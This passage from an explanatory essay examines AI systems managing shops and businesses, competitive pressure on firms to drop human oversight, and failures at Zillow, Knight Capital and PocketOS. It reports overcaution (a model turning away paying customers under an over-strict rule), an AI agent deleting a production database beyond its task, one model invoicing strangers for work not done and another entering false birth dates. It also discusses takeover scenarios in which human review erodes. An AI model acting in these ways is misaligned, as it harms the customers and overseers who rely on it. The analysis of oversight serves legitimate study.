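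Adding an AI boss helped less. Anthropic put a second agent, Seymour Cash, in charge of setting targets and approving financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and these cost the shop the full price of an item, while a discount cost only part of it. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have started making money despite Cash's management. Cash's arithmetic was also unreliable. In one message, it said the shop was $12,287.25 short of its $15,000 revenue target, but the sales figure in the same message leaves a gap of $12,350.80.

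Cash and Claudius ran on the same model and shared many of its weaknesses. When an employee proposed fixing the price in advance for a large January delivery of onions, both were ready to agree before another employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. A second approval adds little protection when both approvers tend to make the same mistake. In the review formula, Cash's catch rate was probably lowest for the errors Claudius was most likely to make.

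Anthropic suspects that training the models to be helpful made them too accommodating for business. When Wall Street Journal reporters tested the shop in their newsroom, they manipulated the AI into giving away its entire stock.

### Managing people at Andon Market

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco run by an AI agent called Luna. Andon Labs gave Luna $100,000, a company card and instructions to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported problems with staff schedules and large unnecessary orders within the first two weeks.

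Schäfer reports in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* that after about four months, the shop had sold 800 products for roughly $25,000. Running the AI had cost about $26,000, or $32.50 per product, which was more than the average sale price of about $31 even before counting rent, wages or stock. Just under $62,000 of the original money remained.

Luna's first dismissal was probably slower than a human manager's would have been. An employee had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, and responded to the lateness with warnings and extra training. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Andon Labs then told Luna to look up its policy and assess whether the employee was still suitable. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at Andon Labs reviewed and carried out the recommendation.

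People at Andon Labs therefore noticed the problem, started the process and made the final decision. The company's co-founder, Lukas Petersson, thought a human boss would have acted much sooner. The delay did more harm to the company than to the employee, because Andon Labs formally employs the staff and guarantees their pay. An ordinary employer that delegated dismissals might not offer that protection.

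The staff also correct Luna's orders. Luna at first decided against price tags, so customers would have had to phone it to ask what anything cost. The employees put up prices anyway, though Luna still set them. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes one employee, Felix Carson, as saying "It's almost like I'm running the store". Carson sometimes ignores instructions to check the back room because that would leave the shop floor unattended. Luna has repeatedly mistaken an electrical cover for a loose coaster and asked him to remove it. Yet Carson considers Luna a decent manager and praises its flexibility about time off.

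In Aghion and Tirole's terms, Luna, the AI, is the uninformed boss. It gives the orders, but Carson can see the floor and knows which orders make sense. This reverses the usual worry that a person keeps formal authority while the AI gains real authority. Better cameras or a better model could shift some real authority back to Luna.

Andon Labs also opened an AI-run café in Stockholm. Fortune (2026) reports that its lead agent advertised for a barista, interviewed applicants by phone and made offers. By November, the café still made fewer than ten sales on most days, and on many days the AI cost at least as much as the café took in (Tuutti, 2026, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*).

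### Newer models with their own businesses

Models can do well in a simulated business, but winning real customers has proved harder. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, which simulates a year of running a vending machine, GPT-6 Astra finished with an average balance of about $15,500.

At the end of November 2026, Andon Labs had three of the newest models run five businesses each for 77 hours, with $1,000 per business. The models chose what to sell. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* shows that all 15 businesses lost money. Faisal (2026) gives the revenue figures in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*.

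| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

The losses exclude the cost of running the models. Ranking managers by profit over three days can reward one that does almost nothing. Astra sold nothing but came first because it spent little. It interpreted a 24-hour delivery rule so strictly that it turned away customers who were ready to pay, and it asked for human help 21 times in a test designed to run without any. Fable made nearly all the sales but spent heavily on advertising.

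A person starting a business would often lose money in the first 77 hours too, and the test had no human competitors. Founding a business is also a different job from middle management. A manager at Block has existing customers, products and colleagues, so these losses are weak evidence about whether AI could coordinate a team there.

The models made different choices about honesty, which matters more for a manager's job. Gemini twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms, while Fable refused to enter a false one. In an earlier test, described in *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), the startup Bottleneck Labs gave seven models $300 each and told them to make as much money as possible. They earned nothing in 72 hours. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that providers blocked them, then sent strangers invoices for $12,431 of work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices.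 Andon Labs had banned unsolicited messages in its test, which may help explain why it had no comparable incident, though most of the models were also different.

### Fewer relays or fewer checks

The case for flatter companies starts with the limit on how many people one manager can supervise, which Dorsey and Botha put at three to eight. A large company therefore needs several layers of managers, and each layer slows information down. They admit that earlier attempts to avoid this hierarchy went badly. Spotify moved back towards ordinary management as it grew, Zappos lost many staff after abolishing managers' titles, and Valve's flat structure was hard to extend beyond a few hundred people. They argue that those companies had no technology that could coordinate the work. This is plausible, but Block has not yet provided evidence for it.

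Removing managers may save far more money than time. Suppose a company has 4,096 front-line employees and each manager supervises eight people. It needs 512 team leaders, 64 managers above them and eight more who report to the chief executive, or 584 in all. If AI lets each manager supervise 16 people, the company needs only 272. It has cut 53% of its managers, enough to meet Gartner's forecast, but has removed only one of three layers. If each manager takes a day to pass on a question, it now reaches the chief executive in two days instead of three. Each remaining manager also has half as much time for each person. Block hopes for a larger gain in speed, because its employees would get most answers from the AI without going through any manager.

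The case against replacing middle managers is that they also correct the information they pass on. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (Hill, 2026) describes how assumptions and doubts can disappear before they reach the person who approves a decision. For example, an analyst might write that sales of tables will rise by 20% if a rival's factory stays closed. An AI summary leaves out the condition, and the director orders more tables. A manager who knew that the factory was about to reopen could have stopped the order.

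But a manager can lose the caveat as easily as an AI can, and in Hill's opening example the analysis passes through both. Passing it through fewer steps would then preserve more of the analyst's doubts. Hill's paper is theoretical and does not test which effect is larger. A company could test this by removing a layer of managers in a random half of its divisions, then comparing how long decisions take and how many it later has to reverse.

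Evidence that managers refuse improper orders is also thin. At Anthropic's shop, an employee stopped the onion contract, and at Andon Market the staff overruled the ban on price tags, but none of them was a middle manager. Senior staff do not always object to improper orders. Cigna's doctors, for example, signed denials in batches. An AI manager might refuse some orders that a frightened employee would carry out. The difference between Fable and Gemini over birth dates suggests that this would depend on which model the company bought. If that model supervised every team and accepted an improper order, no manager in the company would resist it.

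Flattening may also leave fewer people able to supervise the AI. Max Martina, who heads a leadership consultancy, told Goldman that he worried most about what happens in ten years if fewer people get the experience to become senior leaders and experts. Gartner also warned in its forecast that junior workers could lose mentoring and chances to learn. A company that cut its managers this year would not see the effect in its accounts for some time.

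## The argument that competition forces firms to delegate

Block and Cloudflare chose to cut their staff, but several writers on AI expect competition to leave companies little choice about delegating decisions. Their argument applies best to markets where customers go to whoever answers first. Suppose a hotel asks two furniture shops for a price and a delivery date for 40 tables. The argument then runs as follows:

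1. An AI system can prepare the quote in seconds, at lower cost than an employee.
2. The hotel tends to accept the first reasonable quote.
3. Once AI drafts the quotes, the manager who checks them becomes the slowest part of the process.
4. A shop that stops checking sends its quotes sooner and wins orders from its rival.
5. The rival stops checking too, or loses business until it closes.

Neither shop has to believe that unchecked quotes are better. Both managers might prefer to keep checking, and both shops could still stop.

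### Hopeful and worried versions

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives a hopeful version of this argument in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025). He imagines a company whose workers and managers are all AI systems that can do practically any human job. It could copy its best engineer thousands of times. Google, for example, could replace its 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI version of its chief executive, and the copies would share everything they learned. A successful company made of software could also copy itself, which a company made of people can't do, so the best-run companies would spread quickly. Patel is 25% confident that this roughly describes how such firms will work.

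The main outside check on Patel's company is whether it makes a profit. Shareholders would know almost nothing compared with the AI managers, as Patel acknowledges. Profit is also a poor check on errors that harm customers rather than the company. For example, an insurer that wrongly refuses claims may look well run because it is profitable.

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, describes a hypothetical future in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). Companies buy software that recommends business decisions, and managers find that it can run their teams for them. Companies that are slow to automate fall behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with each other and stop using banks because banks are too slow, which leaves regulators without the records they need. Eventually this "production web" uses up resources that people need to survive.

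Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and it ends the same way. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Similarly, persuading one furniture shop to keep checking its quotes would achieve little if customers took their orders elsewhere. Critch therefore recommends reducing the competitive pressure as well as making individual AI systems safer.

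Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies evolutionary theory to AI. Natural selection requires individuals that differ, later generations that resemble earlier ones, and some variants that spread faster than others. AI systems could meet all three conditions, since companies use different systems, developers build new versions from old ones, and buyers copy what works. Hendrycks expects people to check an AI carefully at first, then stop once it has needed no correction for months or years. Systems with looser rules may also spread faster, because an AI told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, and so will sometimes earn more.

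Those conditions imply that some systems will spread, but not which ones. If hotels buy only from shops with a good delivery record, careful systems will do well. Hendrycks accepts that being useful helps an AI spread, but merely appearing useful helps too. Which systems spread therefore depends largely on whether buyers can tell useful ones from those that only appear useful.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct claim about oversight, that companies with strict human oversight would be at a significant disadvantage against those that hand substantial control to AI. The paper also describes pressures unrelated to speed. Employers pay taxes and follow labour rules for people but not for AI, and companies have little reason to train people for work they expect to automate. The lack of training could make delegation hard to reverse. A shop that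 has trained nobody to price furniture for five years can't quickly bring back its checks when unchecked quotes start losing money. Kulveit and colleagues fear that, in the long run, companies and governments will stop serving people's interests because they no longer need people's work.

These are imagined futures and arguments from incentives, and none of them measures whether firms that drop oversight outperform firms that keep it. In *Transformative AI and Firms*, Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs treat competition between companies with very capable AI as an open research question.

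### How two firms can both end up worse off

Suppose the two furniture shops each earn £50,000 a month while both check their quotes. If only one stops, it earns £65,000 minus the cost of its errors, and the other earns £35,000. If both stop, neither is faster than the other, so each earns £50,000 minus the cost of its errors. The table shows one shop's monthly earnings:

| The shop's choice | Rival checks | Rival doesn't check |
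|---|---|---|
| Check quotes | £50,000 | £35,000 |
| Don't check, and errors cost it £10,000 | £55,000 | £40,000 |
| Don't check, and errors cost it £20,000 | £45,000 | £30,000 |

If errors cost a shop £10,000, it earns £5,000 more by not checking, whatever its rival does. Both shops therefore stop checking, and each ends up with £40,000 instead of £50,000. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If errors cost £20,000, each shop does better by checking, so both keep checking. The dividing line is £15,000, the amount a shop gains by being faster than its rival.

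Only the errors that the shop pays for count towards that £15,000. Suppose late and wrong deliveries cost the hotels £40,000 a month. If the hotels recover a quarter of that from the shop, it pays £10,000 and has no reason to check. If they recover half, the shop pays £20,000 for the same AI mistakes and keeps checking.

The example leaves out the manager's wages. If each shop also saved £12,000 a month by not checking, and errors cost it £10,000, each would end up with £52,000. Competition would then have pushed the shops into a change that made them more money, though the hotels might still be worse off.

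The shops might also avoid the trap by watching each other. The first to stop checking gains £5,000 a month until its rival follows, then earns £10,000 a month less than it did at the start. A shop that expects its rival to follow quickly may therefore keep checking. This is less likely to work with dozens of competitors, because one shop's restraint has little effect on what the others do.

### Do faster decisions win?

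The £15,000 advantage is invented, and research on real companies supports the idea behind it only in some markets. Eisenhardt (1989), in *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments*, studied eight microcomputer firms in the mid-1980s. Four made major decisions, such as whether to develop a new product, within about four months. The other four took six to 18 months. Sales grew by at least half at each of the fast firms, while one slow firm went bankrupt and another's sales fell by 30%. A third slow firm recovered after appointing a more decisive chief executive. Eisenhardt called the evidence on performance "tenuous" because many other things affect a company's results.

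The fast firms used more information than the slow ones, compared several options at once and took advice from experienced colleagues. They closely followed current figures on their business, so they already knew much of what they needed when a decision came up. These findings strengthen the case for good preparation more than the case for dropping review. Eisenhardt also warned that snap decisions by an impulsive chief executive might lead to fatal errors.

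Later studies disagree. Baum and Wally (2003), in *Strategic decision speed and firm performance*, collected data from 318 chief executives between 1996 and 2000 and linked faster decisions to later growth and profit. Shepherd, Mooi and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast*, review other studies with conflicting results. Judge and Miller found in 1991 that speed went with better performance in fast-changing industries but not in slow ones. Forbes found in 2005 that new firms that decided quickly were less likely to survive. Perlow and colleagues described a company whose decisions kept getting faster until it went bankrupt.

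Shepherd and colleagues examined 117 strategic decisions at British firms and found that the effect of speed on decision quality depended heavily on how much room the market offered for growth. They argue that a firm can correct a hasty mistake in a growing market but may not survive one in a harsh market. If so, fast decisions are most dangerous where competition is fiercest, which is also where, according to the competitive argument, firms face the most pressure to make them.

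All this research concerns a few large decisions by senior executives, so it applies only loosely to an AI that sends thousands of quotes. In PSG's hiring experiment, which is a closer comparison, the firm gained by hiring more people, even though the whole process became slightly slower.

It is also hard to tell whether competition drives companies to adopt AI. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites US Census Bureau figures showing that AI use at American companies with at least 250 employees rose from 33% in January 2026 to 42% in August. Those companies may have been keeping up with rivals or responding to better and cheaper AI. Saeri and colleagues also examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest companies, almost none of which acknowledged a risk from racing to deploy AI at the expense of safety. But their definition of this risk concerns races between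 AI developers and between states, and a company that felt pressure to race would have little reason to announce it.

BCG's *Why CEOs Need to Prepare for AI-Only Rivals* describes future companies with no human employees. BCG is a consulting firm that sells advice on this kind of change, so its warning is weak evidence that competitive pressure to delegate already exists.

Firms can have good reasons to delegate even without competition. Park points out that AI eases a shortage of managers' attention by sorting cases, suggesting options and summarising long documents, which makes it attractive even when it is sometimes wrong. Several of the earlier cases can also be explained without competition. Cigna stood to save money on refused claims whatever its rivals did, and a doctor whose request falls under Medicare's WISeR pilot cannot take it to a faster vendor. Lower costs do help an insurer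 offer lower premiums, so competition may still matter indirectly.

### The limit on speed

Even where speed wins customers, faster decisions may not make a company much faster. Suppose a mortgage application takes ten days, with eight spent collecting documents and valuing the house and two spent on the lender's decision. An AI that decides 100 times faster cuts those two days to 29 minutes, but the applicant still waits just over eight days, only about 20% less than before.

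In general, if deciding takes a share p of the total time and becomes s times faster, the total falls by

p × (1 − 1/s)

With p at 20%, even an instant decision saves at most 20% of the total time. The same arithmetic gives the time a lender saves by dropping human review. The table assumes that the application used to take ten days, that AI makes the decision 100 times faster, and that human review would add half a day.

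| Share of the ten days spent deciding | AI alone | AI with human review | Extra wait caused by review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8.02 days | 8.52 days | 6% |
| 50% | 5.05 days | 5.55 days | 10% |
| 90% | 1.09 days | 1.59 days | 46% |

A lender in the top row would probably lose few customers by keeping its reviewer. Arbitration is similar, since the parties' own filings take up much of the time. Markets where the first offer wins are closer to the bottom row. The property company Zillow competed in one such market when it raced rivals to buy homes.

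In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that few real tasks require superhuman speed. When a task does, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build a narrow automated tool for the fast part and people keep control of the whole system.

But a company can move down the table as AI speeds up its other steps. If software collected the documents and valued the house within minutes, the half-day review would become most of the wait. This happens in Critch's story, where automated companies deal mainly with one another and even a bank seems slow. The limit on speed therefore protects human review only while the other steps stay slow.

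### How careful firms could stay competitive

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that races to cut safety are an old problem with known solutions. American garment factories, meatpackers, steamboat companies and mines all had such races, because workers or customers bore much of the cost of accidents. They argue that the race ends once regulation makes companies bear that cost. In the two-shop example, regulation would have to make errors cost each shop more than £15,000.

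Narayanan and Kapoor offer self-driving cars as a recent example, and think that caution helped Waymo succeed commercially. Waymo introduced its cars cautiously and became the leader in safety. Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind, while Uber had to sell a self-driving unit known for its lax attitude to safety. Their explanation is plausible, but Waymo also had an early start and the support of Google's parent company, so comparing a few firms can't settle whether caution contributed to its success.

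Liability works best when people can trace the harm to the company, as they can with a car crash. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that social media has gone differently, because researchers still dispute how much harm its recommendation algorithms cause, and competition from TikTok pushed other companies to rely more on these algorithms. Health insurance may be closer to social media than to cars. Where patients rarely appeal, few mistakes are proven, so even a large penalty for each one would cost the insurer little.

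Governments also must be willing to impose the cost. In one version of Critch's story, countries with loose rules attract the automated companies, and stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that accidents mostly hurt people where the AI is used, which gives each government a reason to keep its rules. This is more convincing for hospitals, which treat patients locally, than for online services sold from abroad.

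Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence both politicians and public opinion. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios include only the feedback that makes things worse and leave out organised resistance. Recent events support both views. California now requires that a clinician make any denial based on medical necessity, but opponents of Medicare's WISeR pilot have failed to stop it.

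Some customers may also pay extra for human review. Suppose enough hotels prefer checked quotes that a shop gains only £5,000 by being faster, instead of £15,000. Both shops will then keep checking as long as errors cost each of them more than £5,000. But customers rarely see the review they are paying for, as the UnitedHealth lawsuit illustrates. Unless an independent auditor can certify that a review is genuine, a company can charge the same price for a nominal one.

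The most practical reply is to review only the risky cases. Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of the competitive argument. They think a system requiring approval of every decision usually becomes a rubber stamp or "is outcompeted by a less safe solution". They prefer audits, escalation of uncertain or risky decisions, and automatic stops when something goes wrong.

Suppose one of the furniture shops checks only large orders with tight delivery dates. It keeps £13,000 of the £15,000 speed advantage and avoids £6,000 of the £10,000 in errors. It now earns more than it would by checking every quote or none, whatever its rival does:

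| The shop's choice | Rival checks everything | Rival checks nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Check everything | £50,000 | £35,000 |
| Check nothing | £55,000 | £40,000 |
| Check risky quotes only | £59,000 | £44,000 |

Competition would then favour selective review over no review. If both shops reviewed selectively, each would earn £46,000, less than if both checked everything but more than if neither checked anything.

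This works only if the shop can tell which quotes are risky. The software in the MASAI trial succeeded in sorting breast scans by risk, but a system that rates its worst mistakes as low-risk would not send them to a person for checking. The shop may also be tempted to cut the remaining checks after a year with few problems, as Hendrycks predicts. It could guard against both problems by auditing a random sample of the quotes that nobody checked. The audit would take some of the manager's time but would not delay any quotes.

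## Fast automated actions and large losses: Zillow, Knight Capital and PocketOS

Auditing decisions afterwards is good enough when each mistake is small, but some automated systems can do most of their damage before anyone checks them. Zillow's house-buying business and the trading firm Knight Capital both lost hundreds of millions of dollars before today's AI existed. In April 2026, an AI agent deleted a small company's database in nine seconds.

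### Zillow Offers: paying more to catch up

Zillow, an American property website, started buying houses in 2018. Its service, Zillow Offers, gave owners a quick cash offer, and Zillow then repaired the house and resold it. The *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022), filed by investors who sued the company, describes how Zillow originally set its prices:

1. A pricing model, the Zestimate, estimated the current value of the house.
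2. Human pricing experts adjusted the figure.
3. Other models predicted how long the house would take to sell and how its value would change in the meantime.
4. If the owner liked the initial offer, Zillow inspected the house and subtracted the cost of repairs.

Zillow aimed to make no more than 2% on each resale, so a small pricing error could turn a profit into a loss. More than 100 analysts checked the model's figures against comparable sales, which reduced the risk of overpaying but slowed buying. In February 2021, Zillow began using the Zestimate as its initial offer in some markets. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order* (2022) summarises investors' allegations that this removed the pricing expert from those offers.

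That spring, the model was predicting prices that were too low. Parker and Putzier (2021) report in *What Went Wrong With Zillow?* that resale profits were more than twice what the company expected, but that it was buying too few houses and falling behind its main rival, Opendoor. Executives responded with a plan called Project Ketchup, under which the system automatically added increases, one of up to 7%, to the prices the model and the analysts had chosen. Analysts reportedly found that the system routinely overrode them, and colleagues who complained were told that the model was working as intended. Zillow bought just over 3,800 houses in the second quarter and 9,680 in the third.

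The analysts' review had become nominal. Executives, rather than the model, had taken over the analysts' authority by making a single decision to raise thousands of prices. The Real Deal (2021) reports that Zillow's finance chief acknowledged on a call with financial analysts that the company had chosen to buy homes faster.

Zillow couldn't resell the houses at the same pace. It sold 3,032 in the third quarter, according to Michigan Public (2021), so it ended the quarter with about 6,600 more than it had at the start. An employee quoted by Inman (2021) said each unsold house cost $225 a day in capital, taxes, insurance and other fees. At that rate, the additional houses alone cost about $1.5 million a day.

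In November 2021, Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would close its home-buying business and cut about a quarter of its workforce. It reduced the stated value of its houses by $304 million in the third quarter, or roughly $31,000 for each house it bought in that quarter, and expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth. Shareholders and some 2,000 employees bore most of the harm, while some sellers benefited. A Florida couple received just over $450,000 for a house that local agents had suggested listing at $440,000.

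### Was the pricing model to blame?

Zillow blamed the difficulty of forecasting house prices. Price growth did slow just as its buying peaked, and shortages of workers and materials delayed repairs. But Zillow's decision to raise its offers also mattered. It had made almost 6% on each house in the second quarter and by autumn expected to lose 5–7%, a swing of 11 to 13 percentage points. The investors allege that it raised its offers by an average of 4–8% over the summer. If so, the higher offers account for roughly a third to three-quarters of the swing.

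Zillow's rivals faced the same market and stayed in business, although Opendoor and Offerpad both lost money that quarter. In Phoenix, competitors had begun to cut their prices and purchases by September, while Zillow was still paying $65,000 more than the median home price, though it may have been buying larger houses. An October analysis of hundreds of Zillow's listings across the country is stronger evidence that it overpaid. Zillow was asking less than it had paid for two-thirds of those homes.

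A commentary in GeekWire offers another explanation: owners know their houses better than an algorithm does and tend to accept only offers that are too high. Suppose Zillow bids on 100 houses worth $400,000 each, and half its bids are $20,000 too high and half are $20,000 too low. If 80% of owners accept the high bids and 20% accept the low ones, Zillow buys 50 houses and overpays by $12,000 on average, even though its bids were right on average. Testing the model on past sales would not reveal this. But owners had the same advantage in the spring, when Zillow was making unexpectedly large profits, so that advantage alone can't explain the sudden losses.

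Zillow also said that the business needed too much capital for too low a return, according to ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*. This helps explain why it closed the service instead of returning to slower buying. The investors' claims about Project Ketchup remain unproven, and Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al* lists a trial date of September 2027.

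### Knight Capital: 45 minutes of unwanted trades

Knight Capital was a stockbroker that accounted for about 10% of trading in American listed shares. One of its programs split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. The market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated how this program failed on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) gives the sequence:

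1. In 2003, Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. In 2005, it moved the counter that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and didn't retest the function.
2. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code in place of Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.
3. From 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.
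4. The market opened at 9:30. The eighth server ran the old code, which could no longer tell when an order was complete and kept sending more.
5. Over about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares that it didn't own.

Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10.2 million a minute. It had installed the new code in stages over several days, which is normally a sensible precaution. But the orders that triggered the fault did not start arriving until 1 August, so the earlier stages could not expose it.

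Senior staff saw large positions building up in one account when the market opened, but couldn't quickly tell where they came from because the account collected trades from several sources. Their monitoring screen did not show the account's limit or send alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians looked for the cause while the program kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working. Those servers then began running the old code too.

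The account had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. If Knight's positions grew steadily to their final total of $6.65 billion, they passed $2 million in less than a second. No person could have reacted that quickly, but software that stopped trading at the limit could have prevented nearly all the loss.

The SEC concluded that a second check of the installation could have averted the incident. Checking eight servers once would have been far less work than reviewing 4 million trades. Approving changes to an automated system can therefore be practical even when approving each of its decisions is not.

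Knight's trades also moved the prices of 37 stocks by more than 10%, so some investors paid more than they otherwise would have and others got a better price. The company agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, the first under a rule requiring brokers to control such risks (SEC (2013)).

### PocketOS: a deletion in nine seconds

PocketOS is a startup that makes software for car rental businesses. In April 2026 it was using Cursor, an AI coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task. The agent deleted the company's backups and its production database, which held the live records its customers relied on. The deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The lost records covered several months.

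The founder, Jer Crane, blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (2026) reports that the backups were on the same storage volume as the live data, and the cloud provider, Railway, let a single command erase both without asking for confirmation. Crane has a point, because a tired engineer could have made the same mistake with the same result, but the agent still took a destructive step that its task didn't call for.

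Railway at first indicated that it could not recover the data, and PocketOS began rebuilding what it could by hand. By 27 April, Railway had restored the records, apparently in full (Tom's Hardware, 2026). It also extended its policy of waiting 48 hours before a deletion.

That delay is a better safeguard than asking someone to watch the agent, since nobody could realistically have noticed and stopped the mistake within nine seconds. A confirmation request might have worked, but people who see dozens of them a day may approve them without reading. With delayed deletion, the agent can continue at full speed and the company has two days to notice that something is missing.

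### Did Amazon bring back senior approval?

In March 2026, Amazon's shopping website had four serious incidents in a week, one of which kept customers from checking out for six hours. The Decoder describes a Financial Times report that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer to sign off on every AI-assisted code change. This would have been a new rule, because Amazon did not single out AI-assisted work in its existing code reviews.

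Amazon says it introduced no such requirement. It also says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon added that its own systems had let the engineer's error spread further than it should have.

Press reports of internal documents complicate this account. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that a document prepared for a meeting about the outages originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor, but that the reference was removed before the meeting. A senior vice president also wrote that Amazon would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the shopping site. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports that the measures covered about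 335 systems for 90 days.

Amazon therefore probably slowed down changes to its most important software, but the evidence for a special rule on AI-assisted code is disputed. Extra checks on critical systems would make sense whoever writes the code. If Amazon's account is right, a rule covering only AI-written code would have missed the wiki incident, because a person acted on the AI's advice.

### What decides the size of a loss

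When an automated system repeats an error, a simple product gives the approximate loss:

loss = errors per minute × minutes until it stops × cost per error × share that nobody can undo

The minutes until it stops include the time people take to notice the problem and the time they then take to halt the system. Knight made about 89,000 unwanted trades a minute for 45 minutes. They cost about $115 each, and the share it could not undo was effectively 1, because the $460 million is what it lost after dealing with the unwanted positions:

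89,000 × 45 × $115 × 1 ≈ $460 million

Changing one factor at a time shows what different safeguards might have saved:

| What happens | Approximate loss |
|---|---|
| Trading continues for 45 minutes | $460 million |
| Knight can cancel half of the trades at no cost | $230 million |
| Staff disconnect the system after ten minutes | $102 million |
| Staff disconnect it after one minute | $10 million |
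| An automatic limit stops it after one second | $170,000 |
| Someone acts on the emails before the market opens | $0 |

These figures assume Knight lost money at a steady rate. The failed repair made the problem worse, so the first ten minutes probably cost less than $102 million.

Automatic limits sometimes stop a system that is working properly, which also costs money. If each false alarm had cost Knight $100,000 in lost business, 4,600 of them would have cost as much as the company lost that morning. But a limit that stopped trading several times a day would be a nuisance, and staff might switch it off.

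Zillow's losses built up far more slowly than Knight's. The $304 million write-down averages about $3.3 million a day over the quarter, roughly a third of what Knight lost in a minute. But a house takes months to resell, so Zillow could buy thousands more before it learned what the earlier ones were worth. Employees noticed the problem and complained about the prices, but executives kept buying. A cap on the number of unsold houses would have forced Zillow to slow down even if employees could not persuade executives.

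PocketOS suffered a single error that lasted seconds, so the damage depended almost entirely on whether Railway could undo it. The recovery was complete but came too late to prevent a 30-hour outage for customers.

The furniture shop could use the same product to decide where its refund system needs a safeguard. The manager's Friday audit is enough for wrongly refused refunds, but not for money paid out by mistake, which she can rarely recover. The shop could have the AI approve refunds immediately but send the money a day later, giving the manager time to cancel a batch that looks wrong. Honest customers would wait an extra day, so the shop might reserve the delay for large refunds or for days when the total is unusually high.

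## Laws that require a human to decide

Nobody could have approved Knight's trades one by one, but a person can look at a dismissal, a loan refusal or an insurance denial before it takes effect. Several laws now require human involvement in such decisions. The main ones place different duties on different organisations:

| Rule | Who must comply | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Organisations that make automated decisions about people in the EU | Don't make significant decisions solely by software, with some exceptions | May 2018 |
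| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Developers of high-risk AI systems | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it | December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Organisations that use those systems | Give oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it | The same dates |
| California's SB 1120 | Health insurers that the state regulates | Let only a qualified clinician refuse care as medically unnecessary | January 2025 |

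### Decisions made "solely" by software

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person, such as refusing a loan. A company may fully automate such a decision only if a contract makes this necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Where the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still give their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in.

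Because Article 22 covers only decisions made solely by software, a company can try to avoid it by having a person sign whatever the software proposes, or by splitting the decision with another company. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gives banks a score for how likely someone is to repay. When a rejected loan applicant complained, SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and that the bank had made the decision.

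In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have had little protection, because the bank couldn't explain the score, and SCHUFA, which could, had formally made no decision. The court followed what Aghion and Tirole call real authority, meaning effective control over a decision. The same reasoning could apply to a vendor that scores job applicants, if employers nearly always follow its scores.

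### How a court recognised nominal review

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered whether Uber had used software alone to dismiss four drivers. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber told the court that software applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud, then two members of a risk team made the final decision. Under Uber's internal protocols, they were supposed to consider other facts as well as the software's output.

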